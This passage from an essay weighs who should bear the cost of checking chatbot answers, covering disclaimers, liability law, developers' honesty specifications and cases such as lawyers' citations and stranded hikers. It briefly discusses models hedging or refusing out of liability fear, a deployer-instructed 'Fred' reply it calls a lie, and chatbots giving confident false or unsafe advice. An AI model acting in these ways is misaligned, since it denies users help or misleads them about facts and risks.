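Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies to systems that aren't high-risk. Its original version, which has applied since February 2025, requires developers and deployers to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI for their work. The duty extends to others who operate the systems on a company's behalf but not to its customers, so a bank would have to train employees who use a chatbot but not account holders who ask it questions. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this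 duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage training, so companies should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

### Terms of use and disclaimers

Developers' terms of use make users responsible for most of the checking. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, and not to treat it as their only source of factual information. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and generally limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous year. Someone with a free account who loses thousands of dollars through a false answer could recover at most $100 under the contract, if the limit is enforceable.

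In many cases, a disclaimer doesn't protect the developer from liability. The new EU directive on product liability doesn't allow a developer to exclude or limit that liability by contract, and according to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and a court can disregard other terms that are unfair. A limit on liability is most likely to hold when the user is a business and the loss is purely financial.

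The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, but OpenAI still tried to use them against Walters. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that users own their output and are responsible for it. By that argument, ChatGPT was a private drafting tool and OpenAI hadn't published anything about Walters. The court refused to end the case at that early stage, and OpenAI eventually won on the other grounds described above.

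A disclaimer can still defeat a claim by showing that nobody had good reason to believe the answer. It worked against Walters because the only reader doubted that particular output. It gives little protection to a company that presents a chatbot as its official source of advice, and none to a lawyer, whose duty to the court doesn't depend on what a chatbot's developer promised. Tedone expects the defence to weaken as people trust AI more, because it is more reasonable to believe an answer when most answers are right.

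By the same reasoning, a low-confidence mark on an answer should protect a developer better than a permanent notice under the chat box, because it gives the user a reason to doubt that particular answer. A 98% confidence mark beside a false answer could instead help the user show that relying on the answer was reasonable.

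## Who should carry the burden of checking?

After a false answer causes harm, courts decide who pays, mostly by applying duties that existed before chatbots. Those duties don't always fall on the party who could have prevented the error most easily.

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who later became a judge, put the party who could avoid a loss most cheaply at the centre of the economics of accidents. In a 1970 book, he argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which often means making that party bear the loss even if it did nothing wrong. If a railway can build a barrier at a level crossing for less than drivers would spend on extra care, making the railway pay for collisions gives it a reason to build one. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost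 of preventing them and act on the result.

With chatbots, no one party has all the information needed to decide whether a check is worthwhile. The developer can measure the error rate, but usually only the user knows how serious a mistake would be.

### The case for developers

A developer can run a model on thousands of questions with known answers, while a user sees only a few replies and misses some of the errors in them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers seldom share what they learn about calibration.

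Developers also influence how sure a model sounds. Raicu notes in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* that the opening "Certainly, here is..." became a giveaway of chatbot text, which sounds certain but is sometimes inaccurate. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models in March 2026 to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Removing pointless caveats may make the remaining ones more informative, and OpenAI also claimed that the answers were more accurate. Still, one decision by OpenAI changed how certain the model sounded to all its users.

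In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that the law should require developers to reduce "careless speech". By this they mean plausible, confident text that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single error may do little harm, but they worry that many small ones could add up in science, education and public debate. People rarely sue over small errors, so ordinary liability does little to prevent this harm.

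According to the Royal Society's summary in Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, existing duties of truthfulness are limited and apply only to certain sectors. In a University of Oxford release (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour reducing developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes a standard that covers lies without requiring anyone to prove intent. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements they could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays would probably qualify, since it gave three different dates in three attempts, but a mistake that appears in every reputable source probably would not. Under the proposal, institutions would evaluate systems before and after release, and the standard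 could become stricter as the technology improved.

### One repair or a million checks

A single repair by a developer can also save many users from having to check. If a million people each spend two minutes checking an answer, that takes about 33,000 hours in total, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. At \$30 an hour, that time is worth \$1 million. If a developer could make all those checks unnecessary for less than that, the repair would be cheaper.

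But few repairs make checking unnecessary. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, acting on a wrong one costs \$50, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check costs \$1 of the user's time, so checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of answers are wrong. The table shows the total cost for a million users who each choose the cheaper option, checking or not checking.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Cheaper choice | Cost of checking | Loss from errors | Total |
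|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (before the repair) | Check | \$1,000,000 | \$500,000 | \$1,500,000 |
| 3% | Check | \$1,000,000 | \$300,000 | \$1,300,000 |
| 1% | Don't check | \$0 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |

Lowering the error rate to 3% saves no time, because everyone still has reason to check, but it is worth \$200,000 because fewer errors slip through. Lowering the rate to 1% is worth \$1 million, but only if users find out and stop checking. If they don't find out and keep checking, the total falls to \$1.1 million and the repair is worth only \$400,000.

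Many people never check, as the experiment with the Theta chatbot showed. If nobody checked, the repair would cut the cost of errors from \$2.5 million to \$500,000 by reducing the error rate to 1%, a saving of \$2 million. The 33,000 hours would then understate the repair's value.

In other situations they overstate it. A million people ask about many different things, and correcting one fact helps only those who ask about it. Broader repairs have side effects. For example, training a model to abstain more often also removes right answers. A repair also may not last, because the error could return in the next version of the model. A developer that has released an open model can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

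The number of users matters too. For a developer with a thousand users, the same two minutes per user add up to 33 hours, worth \$1,000, which wouldn't pay for much engineering. A duty that costs every developer the same amount would therefore be hardest on small ones, and might leave only the largest companies in the market. Some users should check answers regardless of what the developer does. Someone with \$50,000 at stake, for example, has good reason to spend two minutes checking an answer that has a 1% chance of being wrong.

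### Who decides what is true?

A legal duty to tell the truth requires somebody to judge what is true. A government with the power to fine developers for falsehoods could use that power against claims it disliked. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate truthfulness, leading to censorship and propaganda. Wachter and colleagues would rely on open, democratic processes, which would make the decisions more visible but wouldn't necessarily protect an unpopular view that turned out to be right.

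Even with impartial judges, penalties for false statements could have a chilling effect on speech. A developer facing them has a reason to keep its model away from contested subjects, and readers would then lose true statements along with false ones. The US Constitution also protects much false speech. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to text that no person wrote.

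These objections have much less force against a duty to report uncertainty accurately. A regulator could require developers to test their systems on questions with settled answers, such as dates and drug doses, and publish how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. The regulator wouldn't have to rule on any political controversy. But this narrower duty would miss much of the careless speech that concerns Wachter and colleagues, because nobody can mark misleading emphasis simply right or wrong.

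### The case for users

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies the rule of *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware", to AI answers. In *AI Hallucinations Show The Human Using LLMs Has An Important Role* (International Business Times), he argues that we don't call a tool faulty because someone used it for the wrong job. In his view, language models don't verify their answers, so the person who uses an answer is responsible for making sure it is suitable.

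Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Alphabet, took a similar position in a November 2025 interview reported in the BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*. He called AI models "prone to errors" and said people should use them alongside other tools and "have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at".

There are reasons to have users check answers beyond companies' wish to avoid blame. Only users know what they will do with an answer, which affects how much harm an error could cause. The same wrong boiling point might lose one person a quiz and cause another to start a fire.

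A developer also can't certify a general-purpose chatbot for every question. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 120 answers without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate for one kind of question is below 2.5%. For 10,000 kinds of question, a developer would need 1.2 million marked answers for every new version of the model. It can automate much of this work and is far better placed to do it than any user, but there will always be questions it didn't test.

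Making developers pay for every error could make answers less useful. Often the easiest way to avoid liability is to hedge everything or refuse to answer, which doesn't help a parent who needs to know tonight whether a child's fever is dangerous. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, rejects "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". When an assistant is usually right, hedges can also lead readers to discard more right answers than wrong ones, as in the earlier example.

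Castro's comparison with tools is fair only if the maker doesn't recommend the tool for the wrong job. When Pichai gave his interview, Google was building its Gemini chatbot into its search engine through a feature called AI Mode. The BBC describes the aim as giving users the experience of talking to an expert. Pichai recommended Google search as a more grounded source, but somebody who follows that advice may get another answer from Gemini.

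BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns* reports that Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged Google to take more responsibility instead of shifting it to users. According to GDN Online, some experts think technology companies should focus on making their systems more reliable and stop inviting users to check the output.

Castro expects people to learn not to believe chatbots uncritically, as they eventually did with Wikipedia. But Wikipedia shows everyone the same article, so a reader who corrects a mistake also corrects it for later readers. Chatbot conversations are private and the answers vary, so a user who finds an error usually helps nobody else unless they report it and the developer acts on it.

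### Blame without control

Telling people to check assumes that they can. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had no real means to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a situation they didn't understand.

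Chatbot users can be in a similar position. They don't see the model's probabilities or its error rate on their kind of question, and a false answer reads much like a true one. Reggie Townsend of SAS, a software company, told International Business Times that the challenge lies with end users, who are prone to automation bias. But if people tend to trust machines over their own judgement, that is a reason not to make them the only safeguard. Training may not solve the problem, since bad advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

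A company might have an employee approve 60 chatbot replies an hour, which leaves one minute for each. If an error gets through, the company can blame the employee, although nobody could have verified the replies at that speed.

Elish's argument is an excuse for accepting a false answer only to the extent that the person lacked time, an independent source or enough knowledge to use it. Someone who had all three could have prevented the mistake, but a warning under the chat box doesn't provide any of them.

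### The case for deployers

A deployer decides where people will use the chatbot, which questions it should handle and whether to present it as an official source of advice. The deployer can also greatly narrow the testing. An airline, for example, can list the 200 questions its customers ask most often and check the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies. A developer serving thousands of businesses can't do this for each of them.

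People who study organisations' use of AI tend to favour this position. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that found warning labels may be a weak safeguard when an organisation offers a chatbot as an adviser. For high-stakes uses, the article recommends audit trails, review processes and a way to escalate problems. The University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech* suggests that courts might come to treat a highly specialised medical or financial system as a virtual professional, with the duties of care a human professional owes a client. Responsibility would then be greatest for the systems whose answers users have the most reason to trust.

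The main objection is that deployers often lack the necessary information. A small shop that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's internal states, and may not be able to tell whether an update has changed its error rate. The shop can test the model's answers about its refund policy, but it can't practically test everything a customer might ask. A deployer can therefore fairly bear responsibility for the advice it invites people to rely on, while the developer owes it accurate information about the model and notice of changes. The objection doesn't apply when one company both develops and deploys the model, as with ChatGPT.

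### What developers say they owe users

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards of honesty for their models. Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does. This matters more when the assistant is less certain or a mistake would do more harm. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it looks like ibuprofen.

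OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose the first four outcomes score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a confident wrong answer scores $-w$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, confidence beats hedging when

$$4q - w(1-q) > 3q + (1-q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1+w}{2+w}$$

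and hedging beats silence when $q$ is above one half. If $w = 0$, both thresholds are 50%, so the model should either answer confidently or say nothing, and hedging is never the best choice. If $w = 4$, it should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 83%. How often to hedge therefore depends on how bad a confident mistake would be, which varies from user to user. A user who tells the chatbot what is at stake gives it a better basis for that choice.

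By default, the assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks. Readers then have to interpret words such as "probably" for themselves.

Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", which it defines as conveying neither more nor less confidence than the model has. It also treats honesty as a near-absolute rule that excludes even white lies. OpenAI also rules out white lies told to make a user feel better.

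The two companies differ on what a deployer may ask for. OpenAI treats honesty as a default that a deployer can override with an explicit instruction. In its example, a company builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." If the model represents the instruction as true, this reply is a lie under the earlier definition for users, and the expression of doubt is part of the lie. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies, and the deployer is responsible for complying with them.

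Anthropic lets deployers rename Claude and have it decline to confirm which model it is, but they may not make it deny being Claude or give false information that could deceive the user. At least as written, Anthropic's rule gives users more protection on this point.

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe how OpenAI and Anthropic intend their models to behave. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec, including matters like tone, so they don't show how often the models were honest about their uncertainty.

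OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false premises. Both changes could help users. But users can do little with a statement about how a model should behave unless they have evidence of how often it behaves that way, and OpenAI still asks them in its terms of use to evaluate the output themselves.

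### How the positions apply in four cases

A lawyer whose chatbot supplies a list of cases knows the stakes, has the training to read a judgment and can often look it up for free, so it is hard to call her a moral crumple zone. Baum (2026) similarly argues in *AI, the game changer* that doctors must verify answers before using them with patients.

The company that sells a legal research tool can sometimes prevent errors more cheaply than the lawyer who uses it. It could build one automatic check for all its customers that compares every citation with a database and removes those that don't exist. The check wouldn't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so she would still have to read the case. Her client has the most to lose and the least ability to check, so the lawyer's duty to check shouldn't depend on what the company has promised.

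When a customer asks an airline's chatbot about refunds, the airline, as the deployer, should carry the burden of checking the answer. The customer has no independent source, because the airline writes the policy. If the chatbot and the website disagree, she can't tell which is right without asking the airline again. The airline could have the chatbot quote the policy page or send refund questions to an employee. The argument that users should check because they know the stakes hardly applies here, since the airline knows roughly what its fares cost.

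It is less clear whether a student should do the checking. Suppose a 16-year-old asks why the Roman Republic fell and gets a good explanation with two wrong dates. Checking 20 claims at two minutes each would take her 40 minutes, and a wrong date might lose her one mark, so most of the checks aren't worthwhile for her. But the same errors could reach thousands of other students, which is the kind of gradual harm that Wachter and colleagues describe. Only the developer can reduce it for all of them at once.

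But students are also supposed to learn how to check claims, so the time they spend on it isn't simply wasted. Castro hopes that language models will teach people to question what they read. A teacher could help by assigning three claims to verify, which takes six minutes and doesn't require the student to guess which of the 20 are wrong. If the school supplied the chatbot, the school should also have tested it on the subjects taught there.

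The last case involves three novice hikers who climbed Mount Shasta in California in August 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon. One of them injured a knee on the way down, and they spent the night in a canyon before rescuers found them. This was one of three incidents that year in which rangers said visitors had used AI.

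Fox 11's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* reports that the hikers told a sheriff's deputy they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and supplies. Authorities said Gemini had advised them to take too little food and water. El-Bawab (2026), in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued*, quotes the sheriff's office calling their use of AI a "critical misstep".

Gemini's part is unclear because the account depends on what the hikers said afterwards. Without the conversation, we can't tell what they asked, whether Gemini mentioned the noon deadline or whether it told them to consult the rangers. Bad advice about water also wouldn't explain why they were still climbing seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. The OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the advice "indirectly" led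 to the men being stranded, but the entry's summary is AI-generated and adds little independent evidence.

Whatever Gemini told them, the hikers could easily have checked the plan by calling the rangers. Unlike Google, they knew their own experience and fitness and could see how late it was. But as novices, they may not have known which parts of the plan to doubt. A developer can recognise that a question about climbing a 14,000-foot mountain is risky, and could have its model give the turnaround time and refer people to the rangers. That small change would help everyone who asks, and would still leave climbers to decide when to turn back.
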